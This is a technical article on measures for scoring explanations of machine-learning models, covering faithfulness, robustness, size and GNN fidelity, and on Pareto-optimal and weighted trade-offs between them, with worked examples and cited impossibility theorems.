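# Pareto-optimal explanations: why explainability measures conflict and how to trade them off

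## Explanations, explainability measures and Pareto sets

A machine-learning model such as a neural network computes its output through a very long series of arithmetic steps, and nobody can read the reason for the output directly from them. An explanation gives a person information about how the model reached its output, such as a list of the input features that mattered most or a short set of rules that imitates the model. Researchers can produce many explanations of the same output, and they compare them with explainability measures, which are functions that each score an explanation on one quality. Common qualities are faithfulness (how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computes), robustness (how little the explanation changes between similar inputs) and size.

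The explanation that scores best on one measure often scores poorly on another. An explanation is Pareto-optimal when no other candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. One output usually has several such explanations, which together form a Pareto set.

Trading explainability measures against each other changes only the explanation, so the model and its predictions stay the same. Trading a model's accuracy for explainability during training is a different problem. For example, *Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization* (Fouladi and Rahmani, 2026) adjusts the model's parameters to lower a prediction loss and an interpretability loss together.

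### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. For a model that scores loan applications, the numbers might be +0.4 for income, −0.3 for existing debt and 0 for postcode. With $D$ features, the explanation is a vector $w$ of $D$ numbers. One such vector is the model's gradient at the input, which takes little compute and measures how fast the output changes when each feature changes slightly. Another popular method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. It treats the features as players, and each feature's number is its average marginal contribution over all the groups of other features that it could join.

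A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the one under study. For example, a decision tree with three yes-or-no questions is a surrogate for a neural network if it reaches the same decision as the network for most loan applicants. Surrogates can be global, covering every input, or local, covering only inputs close to a given one. In practice, surrogates and feature attributions overlap. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple (typically linear) model to the results. That linear model is a local surrogate, and its coefficients serve as a feature attribution. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two by noting that a surrogate makes its own predictions, which can be compared with the model's, while a list of attributions alone does not.

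A counterfactual explanation is a change to the input that would alter the output. For example, a model might have approved a loan if the applicant's yearly income had been 5,000 higher. Methods such as DiCE search for the smallest such changes.

The remaining kind belongs to graph neural networks (GNNs), models that work on nodes joined by edges and compute each node's prediction partly from the features of nearby nodes. An explanatory subgraph is a connected piece of the input graph that accounts for the prediction. Qiu, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Graph Inference with Skyline Explanations*, use a Bitcoin transaction network in which a GNN labels an address "illicit"; an explanatory subgraph there is the part of the surrounding network responsible for that label. They distinguish two ways for a subgraph to qualify. Write $M(v,G)$ for the model's output at node $v$ when it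 receives graph $G$, and $G_s$ for the subgraph. Then $G_s$ is

- factual if $M(v,G_s) = M(v,G)$, so that the subgraph by itself preserves the output;
- counterfactual if $M(v,G \setminus G_s) \neq M(v,G)$, so that the output changes once the subgraph's edges are gone.

A subgraph can be both factual and counterfactual, or only one of these. If the graph contains two separate patterns that are each enough for the label "illicit", each pattern is factual but not counterfactual, because removing only one doesn't change the label. Qiu and colleagues accept a subgraph that meets either condition.

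### Measuring faithfulness

Subhash and colleagues surveyed the formulas for explainability measures in the literature and found that papers use the same name for different quantities and different names for the same quantity. What one paper calls robustness, for example, another calls stability or even fidelity, so the formula is what readers should check, rather than the name.

For feature attributions, Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, write faithfulness in two ways. Let $f$ be the model, $x_1,\dots,x_N$ the inputs that need explaining, and $w_n$ the attribution vector for input $x_n$. Gradient matching compares the attributions with the model's gradient:

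$$L_{\text{grad}} = \sum_n \lVert w_n - \nabla f(x_n)\rVert^2$$

Function matching instead multiplies each feature's value by its attribution, adds up the products, and compares the total with the model's output:

$$L_{\text{func}} = \sum_n \left( w_n^{\top} x_n - f(x_n) \right)^2$$

Both are losses, so a lower value means a more faithful explanation. They can disagree even for a model with one feature. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the gradient is 6 and the output is 9, so gradient matching is perfect at $w = 6$ and function matching at $w = 3$.

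Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, instead measure faithfulness by intervening on the input. They reset a group of features to a baseline value, such as the average over the training data, and record how much the model's output changes. They repeat this for many groups of the same size. Faithfulness is the correlation between the change in output and the sum of the group's attributions, and higher values are better. Subhash and colleagues stress, however, that the baseline has a large effect on the score, and there is no neutral choice. Zero, for example, may mean "absent" for one feature and be an extreme value for another.

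Faithfulness is easier to measure for surrogates, since one can run the surrogate and the model on the same inputs and compare their outputs. For a decision tree that imitates a classifier, the share of inputs on which the two give the same class is a good faithfulness score.

### Measuring robustness

If two applicants are almost identical and the model treats them alike, a person who has seen the explanation for one of them will probably assume that it holds for the other. Robustness measures how safe that assumption is. Tadesse and colleagues again give two losses, one for average differences and one for maximum differences:

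$$L_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{n,n'} s_{nn'} \lVert w_n - w_{n'} \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{max}} = \sum_n \max_{n'} \lVert w_n - w_{n'} \rVert^2$$

The weight $s_{nn'}$ is large when inputs $x_n$ and $x_{n'}$ are similar, so $L_{\text{avg}}$ mostly counts changes between close neighbours. $L_{\text{max}}$ counts only the largest change between $x_n$ and nearby inputs.

Suppose that an explanation is unchanged at nine of ten neighbouring inputs and moves by a distance of 1 at the tenth. The average distance moved is 0.1 and the maximum is 1. Which measure is better depends on what could go wrong. The maximum captures the single bad case, which matters if someone might look for that case to manipulate the explanation, but it also means that one unusual input can determine the whole score. The average is easier to estimate, because a random sample of neighbours gives an unbiased estimate. *Evaluating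 Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino et al., 2026) reports both, using 20 slightly altered copies of each input.

Many papers call these quantities average sensitivity and maximum sensitivity, in which case lower is better. Bhatt and colleagues compare an input only with neighbours for which the model gives the same output. Without this restriction, the measure would also penalise an explanation for changing where the prediction changes, even though a faithful explanation often has to change there. The issue does not arise for a global surrogate, which gives one explanation for all inputs.

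### Measuring size

The obvious way to measure an explanation's size is to count the features with non-zero values in an attribution, or the rules or conditions in a rule set.

A count is hard to optimise because it stays the same while an attribution shrinks from 0.5 to 0.001 and drops only at zero, so an optimiser that takes small steps has no slope to follow. Tadesse and colleagues therefore replace the count with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute attributions, $\sum_d |w_d|$. This sum falls steadily as attributions shrink, and minimising it tends to push small ones to zero.

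Bhatt and colleagues use entropy instead. They first turn the attributions into shares of the total, and then compute how evenly the shares spread:

$$p_d = \frac{|w_d|}{\sum_j |w_j|} \qquad\qquad C = -\sum_d p_d \ln p_d$$

Complexity is 0 when one feature has all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, the natural logarithm of the number of features, when every feature has the same weight. Averaging two explanations with the lowest possible complexity can produce one with the highest. For example, the attributions (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each have complexity 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has complexity ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the maximum for two features.

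The count, the L1 norm and the entropy do not always agree about which explanation is smaller, as some invented attributions over four features show:

| Attribution | Non-zero features | L1 norm | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 4 | 1 | 0.17 |

The attribution in the last row is the largest of the four by the count, but it is smaller than (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) by entropy, since nearly all its weight is on one feature. The L1 norm is the same for those two, and it is twice as large for (2, 0, 0, 0) as for (1, 0, 0, 0), although both point to a single feature. It is an open question which of these measures is closest to a human reader's effort. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as cognitive effort, but concede that the formulas in use all measure some notion of size, and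 that entropy may or may not match how people think about complexity.

All of these measure the size of one explanation, not the set size $k$, which is the number of separate explanations that a method returns for one output. Ten explanations of three features each are a lot to read, even though each one is small.

### Fidelity and conciseness for subgraphs

With GNNs, researchers mostly measure faithfulness by cutting the graph up and watching the model's predicted probability for its original class. Write $P(G)$ for that probability on the full graph. Then

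$$\text{fidelity}^+ = P(G) - P(G \setminus G_s) \qquad\qquad \text{fidelity}^- = P(G) - P(G_s)$$

Fidelity+ is the drop in probability when the explanatory subgraph is removed, and fidelity− is the drop when only the subgraph is kept. High values are better for fidelity+ and low values for fidelity−. If the model gives "illicit" a probability of 0.90 on the full graph, 0.30 without the subgraph and 0.85 on the subgraph alone, then fidelity+ is 0.60 and fidelity− is 0.05, which is a good result on both. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) interprets a large fidelity+ as meaning that the subgraph is necessary for the prediction, and a small fidelity− as meaning that it is sufficient.

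The two scores are graded, probability-based versions of the counterfactual and factual conditions. All-or-nothing versions record only whether the predicted class changes, and *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the probability-based versions are more sensitive. For example, in a two-class problem, a fall from 0.90 to 0.60 does not change the predicted class, so only the probability-based version registers it.

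Fidelity has two weaknesses. First, a model that never saw graphs with missing pieces in training may behave erratically on them, so a drop in probability may partly reflect the strangeness of the cut-down graph. This is the main criticism of both scores in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023). Second, a trivial explanation can get the best scores. *Zorro* (2021), a paper on sparse explanations for GNNs, observes that the complete input, offered as its own explanation, gets the maximum fidelity+. Its fidelity− is also zero, since nothing is missing. An explanation that consists of the entire graph is useless, so fidelity needs to be paired with a measure that keeps the subgraph small.

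That companion is conciseness, which other papers call sparsity. For one subgraph, with $|E(\cdot)|$ for the number of edges, it is

$$\text{conciseness} = 1 - \frac{|E(G_s)|}{|E(G)|}$$

A subgraph with 10 of a graph's 100 edges has a conciseness of 0.9, and one with 90 of them has 0.1. Higher scores are better, but Qiu and colleagues, whose table of measures is a convenient reference, label this formula "the smaller, the better" and later list conciseness among the measures to minimise. That would favour the largest subgraphs. It looks like a slip, because elsewhere in the paper they describe conciseness as favouring small subgraphs, and one of their proofs relies on a single edge having the better score. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) correctly describes the ideal as high sparsity, meaning few selected nodes, with a large drop in the prediction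 when those nodes are removed.

### Dominance, the Pareto set and the Pareto front

Higher scores are better on some of these measures and worse on others. Comparing explanations on several measures at once is simplest if we first flip the measures where lower is better, so from here on, a higher score is always better.

One explanation dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Take four invented explanations of a single prediction, with scores for faithfulness and conciseness:

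| Explanation | Faithfulness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.3 |

If these were subgraphs of a 100-edge graph, A would keep 90 edges, B 60, C 10 and D 70. B dominates D because it is both more faithful (0.5 against 0.4) and more concise (0.4 against 0.3), so someone who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose D over B. A is by far the most faithful of the four but the least concise, and C is the most concise but the least faithful, so neither dominates or is dominated by any other explanation.

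The Pareto set consists of the explanations that no other explanation dominates, here A, B and C. The Pareto front is the set of their scores: (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9). Database researchers call a Pareto set a skyline, which is where Qiu and colleagues' term "skyline explanations" comes from.

Their printed definition of the set contains another slip. It requires every explanation outside the set to be dominated by every explanation inside it, so {A, B, C} would fail because A does not dominate D. The usual definition requires only that each explanation outside the set be dominated by at least one inside it, and B dominates D.

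Because dominance uses only the order of the scores on each measure, we can apply it without deciding how much faithfulness a given amount of conciseness is worth. We would have to decide that to choose the weights in a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. However, dominance only rules out D and cannot rank A, B and C against each other.

Membership in the Pareto set also depends on which measures and candidates are included. If we add robustness as a third measure, and D scores 0.8 on it and B only 0.2, B no longer dominates D. A and C don't dominate D either, because each is worse than D on one of the original measures, so D joins the Pareto set. With only the original two measures, a search that never generates B will also return D as Pareto-optimal, even though B is better on both.

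## Why explainability measures conflict

Several explanations with different scores can be Pareto-optimal only if the measures conflict. Some conflicts follow from the model itself, and no explanation method can remove them. Others come from the formula chosen for a measure, or from a method whose explanations are worse than they need to be. Only the unavoidable conflicts force a user to give something up, so finding the cause of a conflict first can prevent an unnecessary trade-off.

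### Faithfulness against robustness

Suppose that a model computes $f(x) = x^2$, and that we want attributions for its outputs at $x = 1$ and $x = 3$. The gradient is $2x$, which is 2 at $x = 1$ and 6 at $x = 3$. Attributions of 2 and 6 match the gradients perfectly, but they differ by 4, a squared difference of 16. A perfectly robust explanation gives both inputs the same attribution, and no single number equals both 2 and 6. The best one is 4, which misses each gradient by 2 and so has a gradient-matching loss of $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$. (Weighting the two losses gives explanations in between.)

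A cleverer method can't get around this. Whatever attributions $w_1$ and $w_3$ it returns for the two inputs,

$$|w_1 - 2| + |w_1 - w_3| + |w_3 - 6| \geq 4,$$

because going from 2 to 6 by way of $w_1$ and $w_3$ cannot be shorter than going directly. The outer terms are the errors in faithfulness, and the middle term is the change between the two explanations. The same inequality holds for any model and any two inputs, with the distance between the gradients in place of 4.

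The conflict is more serious when the gradient changes more between inputs that count as similar. At $x = 1$ and $x = 1.01$ the gradients are 2 and 2.02, so one attribution fits both almost perfectly. Tadesse and colleagues, in their experiments on simple functions, used a grid of inputs from −5 to 5 in each dimension and gave every pair of inputs the same weight. An explanation therefore gets a perfect robustness score only if it is constant over the whole grid, which is a much stricter requirement than most users would have.

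Subhash and colleagues point out that explanations can also change more than the model's curvature requires. For the two inputs above, attributions of 0 and 10 are less faithful and less robust than 2 and 6, so replacing them with 2 and 6 improves both properties without a trade-off.

The size of the conflict also depends on the formula for faithfulness. Under function matching, where the attribution times the input should equal the output, the ideal attributions for $x^2$ are 1 and 3, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 2. The conflict can even vanish if the inputs have a second feature, which is always 1 and which the model ignores. The single attribution vector (4, −3) then reproduces both outputs, since $4 \times 1 - 3 = 1$ and $4 \times 3 - 3 = 9$. This explanation scores perfectly on both function matching and robustness, but it is misleading because it gives −3 to a feature that has no effect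 on the model.

### Faithfulness against size

The three-feature model $f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ has gradient (3, 2, 1) everywhere, so robustness plays no part. If an explanation may use only two features, the best choice under gradient matching is (3, 2, 0), with a loss of 1 per input. If it may use only one, the best choice is (3, 0, 0), with a loss of $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$. The loss grows because each omitted feature is one that the model uses.

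The conflict starts only when the explanation has to leave out a feature that matters. For $f(x) = 3x_1$, an attribution with one non-zero entry is perfectly faithful, so a longer one would add nothing. A surrogate loses information for a similar reason. A decision tree with three yes-or-no questions can sort loan applicants into at most four groups, and it has to give everyone in a group the same prediction even where the model does not.

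### What linear models reconcile

Tadesse and colleagues consider faithfulness, robustness, low complexity and a further measure, smoothness, which is high when similar features, such as neighbouring pixels in an image, get similar attributions. They claim that all four can be optimal at once only if the model is linear, meaning that its gradient is the same at every input.

An attribution can match the gradient everywhere and be perfectly robust only if the gradient is constant, which means the model is linear. But linearity doesn't guarantee smoothness or the lowest possible L1 norm, which is 0. For the linear model $f(x) = 3x_1$ with two similar features, the faithful attribution is (3, 0). It isn't smooth, because the two numbers differ by 3, and its L1 norm is 3. For $f(x) = 3x_1 + 3x_2$, the attribution (3, 3) is faithful, robust and smooth, but its L1 norm is 6. An L1 norm of 0 requires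 an attribution of zero for every feature, and that matches the gradient only if the model's output never changes. So with the losses that Tadesse and colleagues use, only a constant function gets the best score on all four measures.

Which measures conflict depends on the formula used for simplicity. Entropy is 0, its best possible score, for (3, 0), so a linear model that uses a single feature can be explained faithfully, robustly and simply. However, entropy conflicts directly with smoothness. The attributions of two similar features are smoothest when they are equal, which is also when their entropy is highest, whatever the model computes. The L1 norm doesn't conflict with smoothness in this way, because (0, 0) is best on both.

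### Factual against counterfactual explanations

Whether a small part of the input can be both factual (enough to preserve the output) and counterfactual (needed for it) depends on how the model combines its evidence. Suppose that a graph neural network labels a Bitcoin address "illicit" because of two patterns in the surrounding transactions:

| The model gives the label if | Smallest factual part | Smallest counterfactual part |
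|---|---|---|
| either pattern is present | one pattern | both patterns |
| both patterns are present | both patterns | one pattern |

If either of two patterns is enough for the model to predict the label, one pattern alone is not a counterfactual explanation, because removing it leaves the other, which preserves the label. If the model needs both patterns, one alone is counterfactual but not factual, because removing it changes the label but keeping only that pattern does not preserve the label. In each case, the two patterns together are both factual and counterfactual, but they are twice as large as a single pattern, so the underlying conflict is between meeting both criteria and keeping the explanation small. With ten alternative patterns, a factual explanation could consist of one, but a counterfactual explanation would have to include all ten.

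The same thing happens with tabular data. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example involving the notices in which US lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing credit. A short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments alone add 3, and recent credit inquiries alone add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, so the two interacting factors get 2 each, and a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting late payments or inquiries would. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

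Shanklin and colleagues show why ranking factors by what happens when each is corrected alone also fails for lenders. If a model applies a penalty whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this method attributes the penalty to neither factor.

### Disagreement among faithfulness criteria

Faithfulness formulas can also conflict with each other. Shanklin and colleagues compare three that are in common use:

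- Infidelity uses the attributions to predict how much the model's score will change when the input changes, and averages the squared errors. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the selected features remain. Lower is better, as with fidelity− for graphs.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop when the selected features are removed. Higher is better, as with fidelity+.

Their example has four features that can each be on or off. The model's score is 20 with all four on. Switching off feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, feature 2 by 3, feature 3 by 2 and feature 4 by 1. With only two features on, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. Infidelity tests the attributions by switching off one feature at a time, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two features with the highest attributions.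 The results for three attributions, here called P, Q and R, are as follows.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Q = (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| R = (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Attribution P is best on infidelity, Q on sufficiency and R on comprehensiveness. Any two of these formulas rank at least one pair of attributions in opposite orders. If we treat the formulas as separate measures, all three attributions are Pareto-optimal.

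The model is ordinary. Switching a feature on never lowers the score, and dividing the scores by 20 turns them into probabilities without changing any ranking. The measures disagree because the features interact. P lists exactly how much the score falls when each feature is switched off alone, so its infidelity is zero. But feature 1 matters mostly in combination with features 3 and 4, and with only features 1 and 2 left on, the score falls from 20 to 1. If each feature added a fixed amount to the score, an attribution listing those amounts would be best on all three criteria.

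Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, but a list of two features could mean that the output depends on those features, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to produce the output, which sufficiency tests. They therefore think the disagreement between measures is not mainly due to measurement error and that no single correct formula will resolve it.

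Shanklin and colleagues advise starting from the use of the explanation and justifying three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the model's output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the comparisons into one score. They also recommend publishing these choices and the reasons for them. They test this advice on a procedure for writing credit notices proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. The procedure compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile, which the bank's researchers illustrate with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold instead, because the notice should show applicants where they fell short and because one of the regulator's examples makes a similar comparison. They find no equally good argument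 for or against splitting joint effects in the Shapley way.

So their approach narrows the choice but doesn't always settle it. When an explanation has to support more than one claim, it seems better to keep the criteria as separate measures than to average them into one faithfulness score, because an average would hide that P preserves almost none of the output.

### Impossibility theorems

Researchers have proved that some combinations of desirable properties are impossible for any method meant to work on all models. Each theorem depends on particular definitions, so these results are easy to overstate.

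Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider people who want to change a decision by changing their own input, such as a loan applicant who could pay off some debt. They call an attribution method recourse sensitive if, whenever the person can reach an input that gives a good enough output, the attribution points towards such an input. They call it robust if its attributions change continuously with the input, without jumps. They prove that, under mild conditions, for any measure of the person's benefit from the model's outputs there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

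The function $f(x) = x^2$ shows why a continuous attribution cannot always tell a user which way to change the input. Suppose that a user wants an output of at least 1 and can change $x$ by at most 1. From $x = 0.3$ the user can reach 1 but not −1, so the attribution must be positive. From $x = -0.3$ the user can reach only −1, so it must be negative. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere between these two points, where the user still needs a direction. The gradient, $2x$, is continuous but gives no direction at $x = 0$, even though either direction would work there. A counterfactual explanation that always points to the nearest good input does give a direction at $x = 0$, but it jumps from −1 to +1 there.

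Under the theorem, both properties are still possible for many models, including linear ones. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest returning a set of attributions instead of a single one. At $x = 0$ the user would get both directions, which solves the problem but gives them more to read.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline inputs. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along the straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies them by the distance between the two.

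Completeness can hide what the model does near the input. The functions $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ are both 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so with a baseline of 0, a complete method must give both an attribution of 1 at $x = 1$. But the slope at $x = 1$ is +1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, so a user who takes the positive attribution to mean that raising $x$ will raise the output is wrong about $g$.

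Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version. They treat the user as running a statistical test between two possible behaviours of the model near the input, for example "increasing" and "decreasing". A user who ignores the attribution and picks "decreasing" with probability $p$ will be right with probability $1-p$ if the model is increasing and with probability $p$ if it is decreasing, and these add up to 1. They show that with a complete and linear attribution, the user cannot be sure of doing better than guessing this way. The proof requires a baseline that includes inputs outside the neighbourhood, and a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further off. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

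This result concerns guarantees over all the models in a class, so SHAP may still be useful for particular models. But Bilodeau and colleagues found failures on average in tests on eight standard datasets. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which correctly describes the effect of very small changes to a feature. For larger changes, they recommend changing the feature, running the model many times and observing how the output responds. That seems right if the user has access to the model and a definite question.

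A more recent theorem is about rankings of features. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, that is, strongly correlated. They define these words as follows:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ has the larger attribution in that model.
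- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. This is different from robustness, which concerns similar inputs to one model.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair. This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP.

The main assumption is that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, training can produce one model that gives $j$ the larger attribution and another that gives $k$ the larger attribution. The proof starts with a complete ranking, which must place one of the two above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for every model, so it isn't faithful to the model in which $k$ has the larger attribution.

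The theorem is close to a restatement of its assumption, because if two models disagree about the order of two features, no single order is right for both. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, but this only confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumption. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often the assumption holds. The researchers argue that such disagreement is inevitable if the features play interchangeable roles in the data and training involves randomness, although they concede that one step of the argument is informal. They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68% of them. The paper is a preprint, so these figures need independent confirmation.

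They list three ways to avoid the conflict: uncorrelated features, a training procedure that always produces the same model, and a training procedure with a built-in preference among features. The first is doubtful because two uncorrelated features with equal effects are also interchangeable, and with limited data, either could rank higher after retraining.

Otherwise, at least one property has to be given up. A user who wants to know why one deployed model made a decision can give up stability, because other models that training might have produced don't affect that question. For conclusions about the data or the training procedure, Caraker and colleagues would give up completeness. They train many models, average the attributions and report a tie when the difference between two features is too small compared with its variation across models. If $\Delta$ is the true average difference and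 $\sigma$ its standard deviation across models, they recommend at least $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models. A difference of half a standard deviation requires 11 models. For interchangeable features, $\Delta$ is zero and no number of models is enough, so a tie is the only stable answer.

The authors also say that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem proves that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This is wrong, since SHAP satisfies both.

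### Conflicts that come from weak methods

When a popular method gains on one measure and loses on another, the cause is often that the method is not very good, rather than an unavoidable conflict between the measures. SmoothGrad, for example, is supposed to make attributions more robust by averaging the model's gradient over random points around the input. Tadesse and colleagues found that changing the spread of these points, $\delta$, does not reliably trade faithfulness for robustness.

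The algebra explains two of their results. For a cubic function, $f(x) = x^3$, the gradient is $3x^2$, and averaging it over normally distributed noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\delta$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[3(x+\varepsilon)^2\right] = 3x^2 + 3\delta^2.$$

The averaging adds the same error of $3\delta^2$ to every attribution. The differences between inputs don't change, so robustness doesn't improve. For the exponential function, the averaging multiplies every attribution by $e^{\delta^2/2}$, which is greater than 1. The errors and the differences between inputs both grow, so more smoothing makes the explanation worse on both measures.

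Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Feature Attribution Explanation For Explainable Machine Learning*, report larger-scale evidence of conflicts between faithfulness, robustness and complexity. They then search for explanations that do well on all three. On eight datasets, their explanations were more faithful, more robust and less complex than those of six existing methods. If this result holds, the existing methods could have improved on every measure at once, so comparing them with each other reveals little about which trade-offs are unavoidable.

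Pereira and colleagues' benchmark of 32 tabular datasets shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart. LIME was the most robust of the three methods tested but had low faithfulness, which is consistent with the familiar trade-off. Feature Ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in output, had average faithfulness scores between 0.79 and 0.99, against 0.21 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model. However, the faithfulness measure also replaces features and records the change in output, which favors Feature Ablation, as Pereira and colleagues acknowledge. On Selectivity, a second faithfulness measure that removes features in order of importance, the three methods' averages differed by at most about 0.04.

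The settings may also have hurt Kernel SHAP. It used 200 altered samples for each explanation, too few to determine attributions for the 1,776 features in one of the datasets. Some of its instability was therefore probably sampling noise, which more samples would reduce.

### Correlated and redundant measures

Correlations between measures would help to show which conflicts are common in practice, but few studies report them. Pereira and colleagues report correlations only between each measure and the number of features. The strongest is 0.71, for complexity, partly because they measure complexity by entropy, whose maximum rises with the number of features.

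Their tables group the models into ten bands by predictive performance and list average scores for each, which allows a rough calculation. For inputs that every model classified correctly, the correlation across bands between Kernel SHAP's faithfulness and its average sensitivity is about −0.9. Sensitivity is the opposite of robustness, so Kernel SHAP was more robust where it was more faithful. For LIME the correlation is about +0.5, in the direction of a trade-off, but ten points are too few for strong conclusions. Neither figure contradicts the $x^2$ example. The unavoidable conflict is between possible explanations of the same outputs, whereas the bands contain different datasets, and a dataset with many features can make an explanation worse in every respect.

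Some pairs of measures overlap so much that using both adds little. Keeping a set of features is the same as removing all the others, so the sufficiency of a set equals the comprehensiveness of the remaining features if both use the same replacement values. This is why 19 appears twice in the four-feature example. Tadesse and colleagues note that many published faithfulness measures reduce to gradient matching under certain settings.

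Average and maximum sensitivity often differed in the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, although they look like another redundant pair. For LIME, on inputs that every model classified correctly, the two were almost equal in some performance bands, while in others the maximum was more than twice the average, for example 0.38 against 0.17. The gap could be far larger for Feature Ablation. In one band, on inputs that every model got wrong, its average sensitivity was 0.27 and its maximum was 12.8. Small differences in these tables mean little, because some of LIME's maximum scores are below its average ones, which should be impossible on the same altered inputs.

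Redundant measures can distort a Pareto comparison. If two measures always rank explanations in the same order, including both leaves the Pareto set unchanged. But if they differ only by random error, an explanation that is worse in every real respect can score slightly higher than all the others on one measure by luck, so no other explanation dominates it.

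## Combining measures with weights

When measures really conflict, someone has to decide how much of one quality to give up for another. The weights in a weighted sum represent that decision, and an optimiser then searches for the explanation with the best total.

### LIME's penalty

LIME's original objective has this form. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of an input $x$ as the simple model $g$ that minimises

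$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

The first term, unfaithfulness, adds up the squared differences between the model $f$ and the surrogate $g$ on altered copies of the input, and $\pi_x$ gives closer copies more influence. The second term, $\Omega(g)$, penalizes complexity, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model. The objective has no separate weight, so the definition of $\Omega$ fixes the trade-off. If each feature adds 0.01 to $\Omega(g)$, another feature is worth including only if it lowers unfaithfulness by more than 0.01.

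In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues replace this trade with a hard limit on size, setting $\Omega$ to zero for explanations with at most $K$ features and to infinity for longer ones. Finding the best $K$ features exactly would take too long, so they pick $K$ features with Lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty, and then refit the coefficients without the penalty.

With a limit, the user knows what size to expect, whereas a penalty controls size only indirectly. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that small L1-penalised surrogates either found the most predictive feature or did little better than chance, depending on the strength of the penalty.

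### Property Optimized Explanations

Tadesse and colleagues make the weights explicit. Their method, Property Optimized Explanations (POE), treats the attributions themselves as the unknowns and chooses them to minimise

$$\sum_i \lambda_i L_i,$$

where each $L_i$ is the loss for one measure, such as gradient matching, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight the user gives it.

For $f(x) = x^2$, the gradient is 2 at $x = 1$ and 6 at $x = 3$. With a weight of $\lambda$ on faithfulness and $1-\lambda$ on robustness, and counting the pair of inputs once, POE minimises

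$$\lambda\left[(w_1 - 2)^2 + (w_3 - 6)^2\right] + (1-\lambda)(w_1 - w_3)^2.$$

The two gradients are equally far from 4, so the solution has the form $w_1 = 4 - d$ and $w_3 = 4 + d$. The total is then $2\lambda(2-d)^2 + 4(1-\lambda)d^2$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$d = \frac{2\lambda}{2-\lambda}.$$

| Weight on faithfulness | Attributions | Faithfulness loss | Robustness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
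| close to 0 | 4 and 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 and 4.67 | 3.56 | 1.78 |
| 0.67 | 3 and 5 | 2 | 4 |
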